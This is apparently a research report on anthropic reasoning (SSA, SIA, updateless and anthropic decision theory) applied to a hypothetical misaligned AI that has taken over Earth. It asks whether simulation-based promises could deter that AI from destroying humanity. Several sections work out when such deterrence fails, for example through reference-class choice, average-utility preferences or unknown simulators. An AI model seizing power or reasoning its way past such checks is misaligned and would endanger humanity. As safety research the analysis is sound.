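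Bostrom treats SSA as only a rule for setting credences. He denies that it requires you to think you could have been someone else, or that souls are assigned to bodies at random. He also compares choosing a reference class to choosing a prior probability. Reasonable people can differ over both, and strong evidence can still bring them to the same conclusion. Carlsmith accepts that the comparison helps, but thinks it counts against a theory that it adds a second subjective element nobody can explain.

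This objection would be a serious problem for a takeover AI. With the same evidence and prior, its credence that it is simulated could be 0.1, 1 or 91 per cent depending on which observers it includes in its reference class, and these figures fall on both sides of the threshold. Precedents don't settle which observers to include, since Bostrom lists superintelligent computers among the borderline cases.

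The AI might choose the narrowest reference class, the observers who share its evidence, because this seems the least arbitrary, but it can then fail to learn from what it sees. In another of Carlsmith's examples, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people either way. If it lands heads, one of them gets a red jacket and nine get blue ones, and if it lands tails, all ten get red ones. You see that yours is red. This is ten times as likely after tails, so your credence in heads should fall from 1/2 to 1/11. But if your reference class contains only people who see that their jacket is red, everyone in it has a red jacket however the coin lands, so your credence stays at 1/2.

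A takeover AI could make the same mistake. Suppose it notices a detail that any real takeover would contain but that only ten of the thousand simulations reproduce, which is good evidence that it is real. If its class includes every takeover AI, its credence that it is simulated falls from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. With the narrowest class, its credence stays at 1 per cent as long as even one simulation reproduces the detail. The result that q equals p therefore comes from the narrowest class, which both Carlsmith and Bostrom reject as a general rule.

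Under SSA, an observer's credences can also depend on observers it knows it is not. Carlsmith takes an example from the philosopher Cian Dorr. Beauty wakes on both days however the coin lands, but if it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads, she hears a bell after an hour. When no bell rings, she can rule out one of four equally likely possibilities, so her credence in heads becomes one third. If she instead sleeps through Tuesday when the coin lands heads, SSA gives heads a credence of one half. It is hard to see why an extra waking hour that she knows she is not living through should change her credence so much.

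Deleted software could have the same effect on a takeover AI. Suppose that in both worlds, engineers trained and deleted 999 earlier versions of it. If those versions don't count as observers, its credence that it is simulated is 1 per cent. If they do, its credence is 83 per cent, even though it knows it isn't one of them. A defender of SSA can reply that the astronomy example also relies on observers we know we are not, because most of them would see something else. This is a fair reply, but the AI still needs to know which deleted programs were observers.

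Carlsmith adds that SSA favours solipsism, the view that nobody else exists. If solipsism is true, you are certain to find yourself as you, so SSA raises its odds by a factor of a hundred billion against a world with a hundred billion people in your reference class. An AI with a wide reference class might similarly favour the idea that it is the only mind, running on an isolated computer with no civilisation outside to reward it. How far it would do so depends on how improbable it found such a world to begin with.

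### Unflipped coins and distant events

Some of SSA's strangest results concern future events. Suppose the researchers in the Sleeping Beauty case toss the coin on Monday night, which makes no difference to the experiment because Beauty wakes on Monday either way. Under SSA, if someone tells her it is Monday, her credence in heads should rise from one half to two thirds, even though nobody has tossed the coin yet.

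In a more extreme example from Bostrom, Joe is the only observer in the universe and builds a quantum device with a one-in-ten chance of producing a zero. If it produces any other digit, a machine will make ten thousand clones of him. Otherwise, he will remain the only observer who ever exists. If his reference class includes the clones, Joe should be about 99.9 per cent sure of a zero, because he would be very unlikely to find himself as the original if the clones were going to exist.

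A defender of SSA can answer that we should match our credence to a known chance only when we have no other relevant information. Joe also knows his own place among the observers, which physical chances don't reflect. Bostrom argues on these grounds that SSA is consistent with the usual rule about chances, though he admits the result is deeply counterintuitive. Carlsmith finds this result worse than SIA's confidence in a crowded universe, because it overrides the known odds of a fair process that has not yet happened.

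A takeover AI that only wants to know whether it is simulated can mostly ignore this problem, since humans have either solved alignment or failed by the time it asks. The problem would arise if the AI used a wide reference class to forecast its own future. A plan to fill the galaxies with new minds would then look likely to fail, however well engineered it was.

The apparent control over distant events is harder to dismiss. Bostrom imagines that Adam and Eve, the only people so far, firmly intend to have a child unless a wounded deer passes their cave. A child would lead to billions of descendants, making Adam one of the first two people out of billions. Being that early is very unlikely under SSA, so Adam should expect the deer, even if its ordinary chance of coming was one in ten thousand. In Carlsmith's version, you resolve to create a trillion people unless a rolling boulder swerves away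 from a puppy, and under SSA you should then expect it to swerve.

Bostrom replies that Adam's intention would be a sign that a deer is coming but would not cause it to come, just as a falling barometer is a sign of rain but does not cause it. If Adam tried the scheme, almost certainly no deer would come. He would have reasoned well from his evidence and still been wrong, because his position is very unusual and any probabilistic method misleads a few of the people who use it. Carlsmith is not persuaded, because Adam would still expect the scheme to work before trying it, and under EDT he would pay for the chance to try.

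A takeover AI with a wide reference class would be in Adam's position. In the earlier example, with R_L at 10¹¹, its credence that it was simulated was 0.1 per cent. Now suppose it plans to create 10¹⁵ minds in its reference class if it turns out to be real. The loss world becomes as populous as the win world, and the AI's credence that it is simulated rises to 91 per cent. If it drops the plan, the credence falls back to 0.1 per cent, so its intentions about the future seem to affect whether humans solved alignment years ago.

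Bostrom's reply applies here too, since the plan is at most evidence about the past and cannot change it. An AI that follows CDT would have no reason to adopt the plan just to change its credence. But it still needs a value for q to decide what to do about the Earth, and that value depends on what it expects to do afterwards. Two takeover AIs with the same evidence about the past could therefore treat humanity differently because only one of them planned to populate other galaxies.

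## The self-indication assumption: credence that rises with the number of simulations

Under SIA, a takeover AI's plans for other galaxies have no bearing on whether it is simulated, unless it plans to create minds that share its present evidence. Aliens and deleted earlier versions don't matter either. Carlsmith, who prefers SIA to SSA, gives it the simpler formula of the two. If n is the number of observers in a world who share your evidence, your credence in that world is proportional to

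prior probability × n.

As with SSA, you then scale the results to add up to one and divide each world's credence equally among the n observers.

In 2002, Bostrom used the name SIA differently, for a rule to be added to SSA: your own existence should lead you to favour hypotheses with many observers. The two usages can still give the same result. If Bostrom's rule multiplies a world's prior by the size of the reference class, r, and SSA then multiplies it by n/r, the r cancels and leaves n. Without SSA, his rule would favour any world with many observers, even if they were nothing like you. From here on, this report uses SIA in Carlsmith's sense.

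### Why more copies might be evidence

In the Sleeping Beauty case, SIA gives heads a credence of one third, because the tails world contains two wakings like the present one and the heads world contains one. It gives the same answer if Beauty also wakes on Tuesday after heads and hears Dorr's bell, so it avoids SSA's odd jump in credence between the two versions.

Carlsmith finds a similar pair of cases, adapted from Stuart Armstrong, compelling. God creates ten people in the dark, one in a red jacket and nine in blue, and tosses a fair coin. An hour later he kills the nine if it landed heads, or the one if it landed tails, and then rings a bell. You hear it, so you have survived. You had a one-in-ten chance of wearing red, and an even chance of surviving in either colour, so your credence in red, and therefore in heads, should be 10 per cent. Now suppose God tosses the coin first and creates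 only the people who would have survived. SIA still gives heads 10 per cent, but SSA gives it 50 per cent. Yet whether the others died or never existed seems irrelevant to your credence. Armstrong has since changed his view, for reasons to do with decision theory.

A common complaint about SIA is that Beauty learns nothing when she wakes. Carlsmith answers that although some waking like this one was bound to happen, this particular one was not. He pictures God drawing people from a hat of possible people, which makes you more likely to exist if God draws more of them. He admits that the picture is unsatisfying, partly because an infinite hat would seem to leave you with no chance of being drawn.

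On Armstrong's simpler account, SIA is ordinary Bayesian updating on the fact that you exist, as long as you have no exact duplicates. An outsider who learned that you exist would make the same update. *SIA Is Just Being a Bayesian About the Fact That One Exists* defends the assumption on the same ground. But what the outsider should conclude depends on how she learns of you. If she picks one possible AI from a list and finds that it exists, this favours a world with many AIs. She learns nothing about how many there are if she picks at random from the AIs that do exist, because she would find one in any world that has at least one.

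Exact duplicates complicate this defence. Suppose the incidental details of every takeover, real or simulated, are drawn at random from a vast number of equally likely combinations. If a thousand simulations have different details, some AI is about a thousand times more likely to see exactly what this one sees than if there were only a single real takeover. Ordinary updating then gives the same answer as SIA. If the thousand simulations are identical, they make that observation no more likely than a single takeover would, so the AI's credence stays at the prior. Carlsmith rejects a rule on which an AI changes its credence in response to imperfect copies but not perfect ones, because it also fails in the equal-numbers jacket case, where people who are otherwise identical could learn nothing from seeing a red jacket.

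### From 1 per cent to near certainty

In the separate-worlds case, SIA gives the win world, with its N simulated AIs, a weight of pN, and the loss world, with its one real AI, a weight of 1 − p. The AI's credence that it is simulated is therefore

q = pN / (pN + 1 − p).

This is the formula from the one-world case. Under SIA, the AI's credence that it is simulated is always the expected number of simulated AIs in its situation divided by the expected number of all AIs in that situation. The formula is the same whether p is the share of civilisations that succeed or the probability that a training method works, so the AI doesn't need to know why alignment was unlikely.

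With p at 0.01, and the narrowest reference class for SSA, the credences are:

| Simulations in the win world | Credence under SIA | Credence under SSA | Expected gain from sparing humanity under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.89 planets |
| 100 | 0.503 | 0.01 | 4.5 planets |
| 1,000 | 0.910 | 0.01 | 9.0 planets |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999 | 0.01 | 10.0 planets |

In every row, the AI loses 0.89 planets in expectation by sparing humanity under SSA. Under SIA, Matolcsi's remedy of running more simulations works, and ten are enough. The simulators can also trade the number of simulations against the size of the reward, because an AI following CDT will spare humanity whenever the rewards offered across all the simulations add up to more than 99 planets. For example, a thousand simulations could each offer a tenth of a planet.

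These figures assume that a civilisation which wins will keep its promise. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* gives a reason to doubt this. A civilisation that wants to run simulations cannot be sure that it isn't simulated. If it is, each layer it adds uses computing power from the layers beneath, and that power might run out. Whoever runs those layers might also shut down any simulation that starts running its own. A civilisation that cares about its survival therefore has a reason not to simulate conscious beings.

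Suppose this fear stops all but one winner in a hundred. The AI's credence that it is simulated falls from 91 per cent to 9.2 per cent under SIA, just above the threshold of one in eleven, and from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent under SSA. If the AI follows SIA, the remaining winners can make up for the others by each running a hundred times as many simulations.

In the separate-worlds case, q is also the AI's credence that humans solved alignment, because simulated takeovers happen only if they did. With a thousand simulations, an AI that follows SIA is 91 per cent sure that humans succeeded, and with a million it is 99.99 per cent sure. Everything it sees, including its own aims, suggests that they failed, but simulated AIs in the world where humans succeeded would see the same failure, staged for them. The AI started out 99 per cent sure that the training method did not work, and it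 has learned nothing more about the method. Its new confidence comes only from the number of simulations that people would run if the method worked. Even if the method had a one-in-a-million chance of working, the AI would be 99.9 per cent sure that it had worked if success would lead people to run a billion simulations.

### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA has the same structure. In his thought experiment, physicists in 2100 have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates that fit the evidence equally well. The first implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the second implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary because, under SIA, the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely.

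Carlsmith grants that this is a bad result, but thinks we should be open to accepting it. The philosopher reasons in the same way as someone who answers one third in the Sleeping Beauty case. If two wakings after tails make tails twice as likely as heads, a trillion wakings should make it a trillion times as likely, and there seems to be no number at which the reasoning should stop. SSA can lead to the same result. If both theories also posit enough other observers in the reference class, the people who share our evidence make up a fraction of the class about a trillion times larger under the second theory, so SSA favours that theory as strongly as SIA does.

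One might accept one third for Beauty but reject the philosopher's conclusion, arguing that a coin has a known chance of landing heads while a theory of physics has no known chance of being true. Carlsmith doubts that this difference matters. If it does, a takeover AI that is unsure whether a training method works is in the philosopher's position and can't use the coin case to justify its 91 per cent. In *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, Ćirković treats SIA as an attempt to escape the Doomsday argument and finds several of the arguments for SIA flawed or inconclusive.

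SIA also has trouble with infinite worlds. A world with infinitely many observers who share your evidence outweighs any finite world, so if you give such worlds any prior probability, SIA makes you certain that you are in one, but it doesn't determine which. In Carlsmith's example, God tosses a coin and creates an infinite line of people. If it lands heads, one person in every million gets a red jacket and the rest get blue ones, and if it lands tails, everyone gets a red one. Your jacket is red, which should be strong evidence for tails. But both worlds contain infinitely many people in red jackets, so SIA multiplies both priors by infinity and gives no answer. *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* raises the same problem for deciding whether you are a creature on a planet or a brain that formed by chance in nearly empty space, since an infinite universe could contain infinitely many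 of each with your exact experience.

SSA has trouble with the jackets too, because its share n/r becomes infinity divided by infinity. One repair for SIA is to compare the densities of observers in space, much as Bostrom does with the simulated share. Carlsmith objects that your credences would then change if the same people moved closer together, and that the density might not converge to any value.

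For a takeover AI that follows SIA, this rules out the small universe first used to illustrate the separate-worlds case. The case still works in an infinite universe if every civilisation uses the same training method. If the method works, simulated takeover AIs are a thousand times as dense as real ones would be if it failed, so comparing densities again gives a credence of 91 per cent. Without some fix like this, the AI has no credence to act on.

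### Whether the simulation argument needs SIA

Someone who rejects SIA for these reasons can still accept the classic simulation argument, but that argument doesn't show that the AI is probably simulated. It concerns what you should believe if most people with experiences like yours are simulated, and it requires only equal credence across observers within one world, which both SSA and SIA give. It leaves open how likely such a world is. In the separate-worlds case, it shows only that the AI is simulated if the win world is actual, which the AI already knew.

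Carlsmith notes that SSA and SIA can disagree on this remaining question. SIA raises the probability of worlds with many simulations. SSA with a wide reference class may lower it, because a civilisation that can run many simulations probably has even more citizens outside them, and most of those citizens would know their civilisation was advanced. Seeming to live early in history is then evidence against such a world.

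Thomas (2024; working paper 2021), in *Simulation Expectation*, tries to show that we are probably simulated without assuming that most people are. He first supposes that he is real, which makes his evidence a fair guide to what a civilisation like his might do later. Even a small chance that it will run an enormous number of simulations then makes the expected ratio of simulated to real people high. He proves that the odds of being simulated are at least as high as this expected ratio if the rest of his evidence makes no difference.

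In his example, if you are real, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody is simulated and a 10 per cent chance that there are a hundred simulated people for every real one, so the expected ratio of simulated to real people is ten. Being real in a world without simulations is nine times as likely as being real in a world with them. In a world with simulations, you give equal credence to being each person, so being simulated is a hundred times as likely as being real there. The odds of being simulated are therefore 100 to 9 + 1, or ten to one.

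Thomas assumes equal credence only within a world, but his 90 and 10 per cent are probabilities given that you are real, and these are calculated differently under SSA and SIA. Suppose that the two worlds have ordinary prior probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent and contain equally many real people. Under SIA, those figures stay the same given that you are real, which yields Thomas's odds of ten to one that you are simulated. Under SSA with the narrowest reference class, you would be very unlikely to be real in the world with simulations, so that world's probability falls from 10 to about 0.1 per cent given that you are real. The expected ratio of simulated to real people is then only 0.11, and the odds are about nine to one against being simulated. Carlsmith similarly warns against assuming that people who accept the simulation argument can keep their ordinary expectations about the future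 on the supposition that they are real.

Thomas's result sets no useful minimum on the odds in the separate-worlds case. If the takeover AI is real, it is in the loss world, where nobody runs simulated takeovers, so the expected ratio is zero. The argument is stronger for people because a world with simulated people normally contains real ones too, whereas the win world contains no real takeover AI. In the one-world case, the expected ratio is a thousand to ninety-nine, which gives 91 per cent as before.

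The AI might also look for simulations running inside its own world to judge whether it is in one. Thomas argues that finding them could be evidence that it is not. If real people ran a hundred simulated worlds, and each of those ran a hundred more that ran none, 99 per cent of all worlds would contain no simulations.

### Whose simulation it is

SIA favours whichever hypothesis contains the most copies of the AI, whatever the copies are for. Xu's *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* applies this to people. As Carlsmith reports the argument, SIA should make us suspect that we are in a simulation run by a powerful civilisation that devotes much of its resources to simulating people at our stage of history. Carlsmith replies that the same reasoning leads to much stranger simulators. A civilisation obsessed with simulating your exact experience at this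 moment, over and over, would contain many more copies of you. He compares this to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises a reward so large that it outweighs any doubt about whether he can deliver it. Similarly, the number of copies of you in a hypothesis can increase faster than its prior probability falls.

The same thing could happen to a takeover AI. Suppose it gives a prior probability of one in a million to a world where simulators with unknown aims run a billion takeovers. Adding this hypothesis to the separate-worlds case gives:

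| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Takeover AIs | Credence under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans lost, and the AI is real | about 0.99 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Humans won, and reward mercy | 0.01 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Simulators with unknown aims | 0.000001 | 1,000,000,000 | 98.9% |

The AI is now 99.9 per cent confident that it is simulated, but only 1 per cent confident that it is in a simulation whose makers have promised to reward mercy.

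This doesn't by itself defeat deterrence. If the unknown simulators offer no rewards, or are as likely to reward conquest as mercy, they don't affect the AI's decision. The AI is still ten times as likely to be in one of the promised simulations as to be real, and sparing humanity gains it about a tenth of a planet in expectation. But if the unknown simulators would on average give even slightly over a tenth of a planet more for conquest than for mercy, the AI should take the Earth. Its decision then depends on a small bias in its guess about simulators it knows almost nothing about. Under SSA with the narrowest reference class, the AI's credence that it is in one of their simulations would stay at about one in a million, and they could change its decision only by offering enormous rewards. In the one-world case, SSA doesn't limit their influence in this way, because they would exist in the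 same reality and their copies would count in proportion to their number.

*What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises the question of why simulators would favour AIs that treat humans well, and concludes that such ideas are very unlikely to persuade a superintelligence to spare us. A public promise answers the question only for the people who make it. Other simulators might be researchers who study takeovers and have no interest in rewarding anyone, or AIs that reward conquest, including a real takeover AI that simulates its own past to reassure its earlier self. If the AI follows SIA, the humans who made the promise can respond by running more simulations. But they would need more than a hundred thousand, a hundred times as many as in the example, before the AI thought it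 was more likely to be in one of theirs than in one run by the unknown simulators.

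## Updateless and anthropic decision theory: one policy for every copy

An AI that follows SSA or SIA works out how likely it is to be simulated and then acts on that credence. Some decision theorists think it should skip the first step. If an AI has many copies that all decide alike, it is in effect choosing for all of them. It can look for the choice that would have the best results if every copy made it, without needing to know which copy it is.

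In September 1997, the computer engineer Wei Dai sent a question about copying and probability to the Extropians, a transhumanist mailing list. After trying for years to make such probabilities work, he decided that they should play no part in the decisions of agents that can copy themselves. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates to August 2009, he described what people later called updateless decision theory (UDT).

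### One decision in many places

Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which takes all the AI's memories and observations as input and must return an output. Each possible world is like a larger program that may run this algorithm once, many times or never. The algorithm returns the same output every time a world runs it on the same input, and so does any other algorithm that always gives the same answers. It should therefore choose the output whose combined effects across all the worlds best satisfy the AI's preferences, weighting each world by its prior probability.

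A takeover AI's decision to spare humanity therefore takes effect a thousand times in the win world and once in the loss world, and the algorithm doesn't need to determine which run it is in. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) expresses this as "You're all your copies at once."

The theory is updateless because the algorithm still considers the worlds that its observations have ruled out when it chooses. This makes a difference in counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in 2009. Omega, a very reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after heads. The coin lands heads. Under CDT and EDT you should refuse, since paying now only loses you money. But LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that, before the toss, someone who followed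 either theory would have seen the value of agreeing to pay.

In Dai's version, the agent starts with $100. A policy of paying leaves it with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 either way. Under UDT, the agent pays even though it has already seen heads.

An updateless agent still uses evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an AI watches someone draw balls from an urn of five red and five white balls, and must state the probability of red before each draw. The policy with the best average score bases each answer on the balls that remain, so after seeing one red ball drawn, the AI answers 4/9, the same answer ordinary updating gives. What the agent sees determines which part of its policy applies, but doesn't change the probabilities it used to compare policies.

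Dai's first version chose an output for each input separately, which can fail when copies with different inputs need to coordinate. Suppose two copies see the numbers 1 and 2, and win a prize only if they give different answers. Neither copy can find the right answer by considering its own input alone. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes the repaired version, in which the algorithm calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, picks the best mapping, and only then looks up its actual input. A takeover AI would need this version if its simulated copies had slightly different inputs, for example because they saw different engineers' names.

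### Dai's advice and his second thoughts

In 2010 Dai applied the idea to the simulation argument. He advised people to think of themselves as all of their copies, both the one in 2010 and any in later simulations of that year, and to decide for all of them. Someone who follows this advice can still care about some copies more than others. They might think that the real copy's decisions have by far the most important consequences, and so act mostly as if it were the only one. Bostrom's greedy paperclip maximiser reasons much like this when it ignores the possibility that it is simulated.

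Fifteen years later, Dai had come to think that his influence through copies in simulations mattered about as much as his influence through copies in base reality, the level that nobody is simulating. He gave four reasons:

- There are probably universes with vastly more computing power than ours, and therefore more simulations containing him than he had thought.
- Simulators could have many motives besides an interest in their ancestors. They might want to trade with distant civilisations, learn about aliens or the superintelligences that exist elsewhere, collect philosophical ideas, entertain themselves or do good.
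- He had been lucky in ways that seemed more likely if he was in a simulation.
- Civilisation was doing badly, and seemed likely to go through the transition to advanced AI without much thought, which made it less valuable to try to influence base reality.

He now writes partly for any simulators who might be reading. When a reader questioned him about the first reason, he agreed that the whole subject was very hard to reason about and called his view a best guess.

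His point about luck has an updateless version, although it sounds like the kind of probability he had rejected. If most of the copies who enjoy such luck are simulated, a policy for lucky people takes effect mostly in simulations. His last reason concerns how much the real copies can achieve rather than how many copies there are. Outside payment also affects a takeover AI's choice through the stakes rather than the number of copies, because it raises the stakes of each simulated copy's decision.

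### Why the usual arguments for probability don't help

Armstrong proposed a closely related theory, anthropic decision theory (ADT), in 2011 and revised it in 2017. It uses the prior probability of each world but no self-locating credence. He argues that probability is the wrong tool here because the usual arguments for assigning probabilities don't determine whether to use SSA or SIA.

One such argument appeals to long-run frequencies. Over many runs of the Sleeping Beauty experiment, a Beauty who always guessed heads would be right in a third of her wakings but half of the experiments. Nobody disputes these frequencies, but to use them we have to choose whether to count wakings or experiments. We face the same choice if we appeal to degrees of belief instead. Someone with well-calibrated beliefs who gives heads a probability of one half expects to be wrong half the time, but this could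 mean half of the times she is asked or half of the experiments.

Cox's theorem shows that any reasonable way of measuring uncertainty must follow the rules of probability. Beauty can use these rules to revise her probabilities, but they don't determine which ones she should start with, and both SSA and SIA follow them.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose Beauty gives heads a credence of one half whenever she wakes. On Sunday she pays 75p for a coupon worth £1.50 if the coin lands tails, and at each waking she pays 50p for a coupon worth £1 if it landed heads. After heads she has lost 75p and gained 50p, and after tails she has gained 75p and lost 50p twice, so she is 25p worse off either way. The argument that she should therefore have answered one third assumes that, after tails, she adds up the losses from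 both wakings. If at each waking she cares only about that waking's bet and the one from Sunday, she is 25p better off after tails, so the loss is not guaranteed. Armstrong thinks the philosophers who have defended SIA in this way have assumed, without saying so, how much each copy values the others.

He considers this failure one of the strongest reasons to give up on ordinary probability in such cases. He thinks intuition is no better guide, because our ancestors never encountered duplication and so we could not have evolved reliable intuitions about it.

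A credence can also depend on the choice it is supposed to guide. In the absent-minded driver problem, a man's route has two identical motorway exits, and at either one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. If his policy is always to leave, he must be at the first exit, but if his policy is always to drive on, he is equally likely to be at either. He therefore has to choose a policy before he can say how likely he is to be at the first exit.

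### Three principles of decision

Armstrong replaces the missing probabilities with three principles, starting with the most intuitive.

Anthropic diachronic consistency means that an agent can commit itself to a later decision, unless its later self has forgotten the commitment or wants something different. Beauty can commit herself by leaving money with someone on set conditions, making a public promise, or deciding to be consistent. On Sunday she can bind both her Monday and Tuesday selves, but on Monday she can't bind her Tuesday self because she won't remember the commitment.

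The principle of irrelevant outside details covers agents who had no Sunday before the experiment. If two problems offer identical agents the same choices, with the same consequences and probabilities, the agents should choose alike, however the problems came about. Armstrong supports this by imagining that Beauty has also forgotten everything before Monday, and that someone offers to sell her those memories back for long enough to make her decision. She shouldn't pay, because the memories wouldn't help her decide.

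The principle of irrelevant inside details is more controversial. Two identical Beauties can't make different decisions, so some combinations of choices are impossible. Armstrong calls such decisions linked. Under the principle, if two situations allow the same linked decisions, and each is worth the same to each agent in both situations, the agents should choose alike in both. A follower of CDT could object that this assumes EDT without saying so. Armstrong replies that even a CDT follower would want everyone else, including their own future copies, to obey the principle. Only selfish agents need it, and he suggests thinking of it as a deal that would benefit all of them.

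### What Beauty should pay

Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Armstrong looks for x, the highest price she should pay for it. All her copies will make the same decision, so if she buys at all, she buys one coupon after heads and two after tails.

Suppose she is non-indexical, meaning that she wants some outcome in the world and doesn't care who brings it about or who benefits. Every pound goes to the same cause, so her expected gain is

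½ × 2(1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2,

and she should pay up to two thirds of a pound. The same goes for a Beauty who wants to maximise the total welfare of everyone, or just of her copies. If she cares about the average welfare of her copies instead, the second coupon after tails adds nothing to the average. Her expected gain is ½(1 − x) − ½x, and she should pay only up to 50p.

If she averages over other people as well, the price rises. It is about 65p with ten others in each world, and approaches two thirds of a pound with very many, because one more copy hardly changes the size of the population. SSA gives similar results as its reference class grows. Armstrong thinks the two puzzles are closely analogous, and that the people Beauty cares about correspond to the reference class.

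Selfish Beauties are harder to analyse because it isn't clear what they want. Armstrong calls the two copies Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. Both exist after tails, but only one exists after heads, and it is equally likely to be either. A physically selfish Sleeping Beauty cares about one particular body, so she doesn't care what happens in a world that contains only Snow White. If she buys the coupon for £x, she gains £(1 − x) with probability one half and loses £x with probability one quarter, so she should pay up to two thirds of a pound. A psychologically selfish Sleeping Beauty also ignores Snow White after tails, but after heads she cares about whichever of them exists, since that person is mentally just like her. Her probability of losing £x is therefore one half, so she should pay only up to 50p.

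Stories about teleporters illustrate the difference. A psychologically selfish agent would happily use a machine that scanned it, built a copy elsewhere and destroyed the original, but a physically selfish one might refuse. Both act selfishly in the ordinary sense as long as nobody is duplicated, and Armstrong doesn't think "selfish" describes one better than the other.

### A policy for the takeover AI

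The loss world corresponds to the coin toss outcome with one waking, and the win world to the outcome with N wakings. No earlier AI existed that could commit both the real takeover AI and the simulated ones to one policy, so Armstrong's argument for a shared policy also requires the principle of irrelevant outside details.

An AI that values the total resources its copies obtain should spare humanity if

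pNr > (1 − p)c.

In the example, this means comparing 100 planets with 0.99. The AI doesn't need a view about whether it is simulated, and it can still think that humans had only a 1 per cent chance of solving alignment. Sparing humanity remains the better policy until p falls below about one in ten thousand. This is the most important case for the proposal, because a paperclip maximiser wants paperclips whichever copy makes them, which makes it non-indexical in Armstrong's sense.

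The calculation assumes that ten thousand planets are worth ten thousand times as much as one. Dai's *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* gives a reason for caution about adding up value across copies in this way. The axiom holds that if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a chance of A to the same chance of B, whatever happens otherwise. This is sensible when only one outcome will occur. But if the chance concerns which copy you are, the other outcomes may also happen to your other copies, and they could affect how much you value A. An AI that cared less about each extra planet would value the tenth planet for its thousandth copy much less than the first planet for its first copy.

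An AI that values the average outcome per copy compares pr (0.1 planets) with (1 − p)c (0.99 planets) and refuses to spare humanity. As under SSA with the narrowest reference class, N doesn't affect the decision, and only a reward of more than 99 planets would change it. In the one-world case, however, the AI spares humanity. Among a hundred civilisations, that policy gives a thousand simulated AIs ten planets each and takes one planet from each of ninety-nine real AIs, for an average gain of about nine planets.

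Averaging over a larger group can also change the decision. Suppose the AI cares equally about nine other AIs that exist in both worlds and that its choice doesn't affect. The gain in the win world is then averaged over 1,009 AIs, and the loss in the loss world over ten. After weighting by probability, the gain is 0.0991 planets and the loss is 0.0990, so the AI narrowly chooses to spare humanity. The others in the group can't be humans, since an AI that cared about human welfare would hardly need a reward to spare them.

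If the group is much larger in the win world, the AI becomes harder to deter. With 10¹⁵ members there and 10¹¹ in the loss world, each copy's reward would have to exceed 990 planets, as under SSA with reference classes of those sizes. Armstrong explains the Doomsday argument in the same way. Suppose humanity has an even chance of surviving, and survival would make its total population ten times larger. Someone who cares about average welfare would prefer a coupon that pays £1 if they win an unrelated coin toss to one that pays £1 if humanity survives, because a pound raises the average less in a larger population. This preference makes them look afraid of doom, even though they think survival is exactly as likely as winning the toss.

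### Selfish takeover AIs

Some AIs may want planets only for themselves, and the reward can influence them only if the simulators give it to the particular copy that earned it. A psychologically selfish AI values one copy in the win world and whichever copy exists in the loss world, so it makes the same comparison as the AI that averages over its copies, and refuses.

Armstrong's calculation for a physically selfish AI depends on the assumption that the one AI in the loss world is equally likely to be any of the thousand that could exist in the win world. By sparing humanity, any particular AI then has a 1 per cent chance of gaining ten planets and a slightly less than one in a thousand chance of losing one. Its expected gain is about a tenth of a planet, so it spares humanity.

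That symmetry is plausible for Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, but less so for takeover AIs. The real AI and the simulated ones would run on different machines built by different people, so by a physical standard they may be different individuals. Sparing humanity gains nothing for an AI that could only ever have been the real one and loses nothing for an AI that could only ever have been simulated, so different policies would be best for them, even though neither knows which it is.

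One solution is a veil of ignorance, in which each AI chooses as though it might turn out to be any of the 1,001 possible AIs. This gives pNr > (1 − p)c again, and humanity is safe. However, some of those AIs don't exist, and Armstrong is unsure whether a veil can include not knowing whether one exists. The AI could instead estimate how likely it is to be each of them, but that would be a self-locating credence. In the one-world case all the AIs exist, but the real and simulated ones still have different goals, so a selfish AI again needs more than ADT to choose between them.

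A selfish AI could also change its mind just because it learned its serial number. Suppose every takeover AI has a number from 1 to 1,000. Each number appears once in the win world, and the real AI's number is random. An AI that averages over its possible selves at first refuses to spare humanity. Then it sees that its number is 417. If it now ignores worlds that contain no AI with that number, it faces the same comparison as the physically selfish AI and spares humanity. Any other number would have had the same effect, so the AI could have predicted the change before it looked. Armstrong says of a similar case that such an agent has mixed up two kinds of selfishness and has no coherent preferences. If it consistently valued whichever copy existed in the loss world, its number would make no difference.

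### Copies that are not identical

So far all the copies have been identical, so they must decide alike. But the simulators would probably get some details wrong, including details of the AI's mind. Armstrong deals with this by defining a linking, which is any restriction on the combinations of decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if both agents make it true by believing it. For example, identical agents who believe they will choose alike do choose alike. If they believe they will choose differently, they still reason in the same way from that belief and choose alike, so the belief is false.

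An ADT agent accepts a self-confirming linking with any other agent that would do the same. It then picks the option with the highest expected utility given the linking, using the ordinary prior probabilities of the worlds. Armstrong illustrates this with non-indexical Beauties who each have an even chance of valuing the coupon at 5p more than its face value. If the price is below two thirds of a pound or more than 5p above that, they can safely assume they will decide alike. Between those prices they can't, because reasoning from that assumption could lead them to different decisions.

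So small errors in a simulated takeover AI needn't matter much. Suppose the real AI and its simulated versions all want as many paperclips as possible but make different estimates of how many planets they would give up by sparing humanity. With the other figures unchanged, sparing humanity is the better joint policy if it means giving up fewer than about 101 planets. If all their estimates are well below that, they can assume that they will all spare humanity, and they make this true by acting on it.

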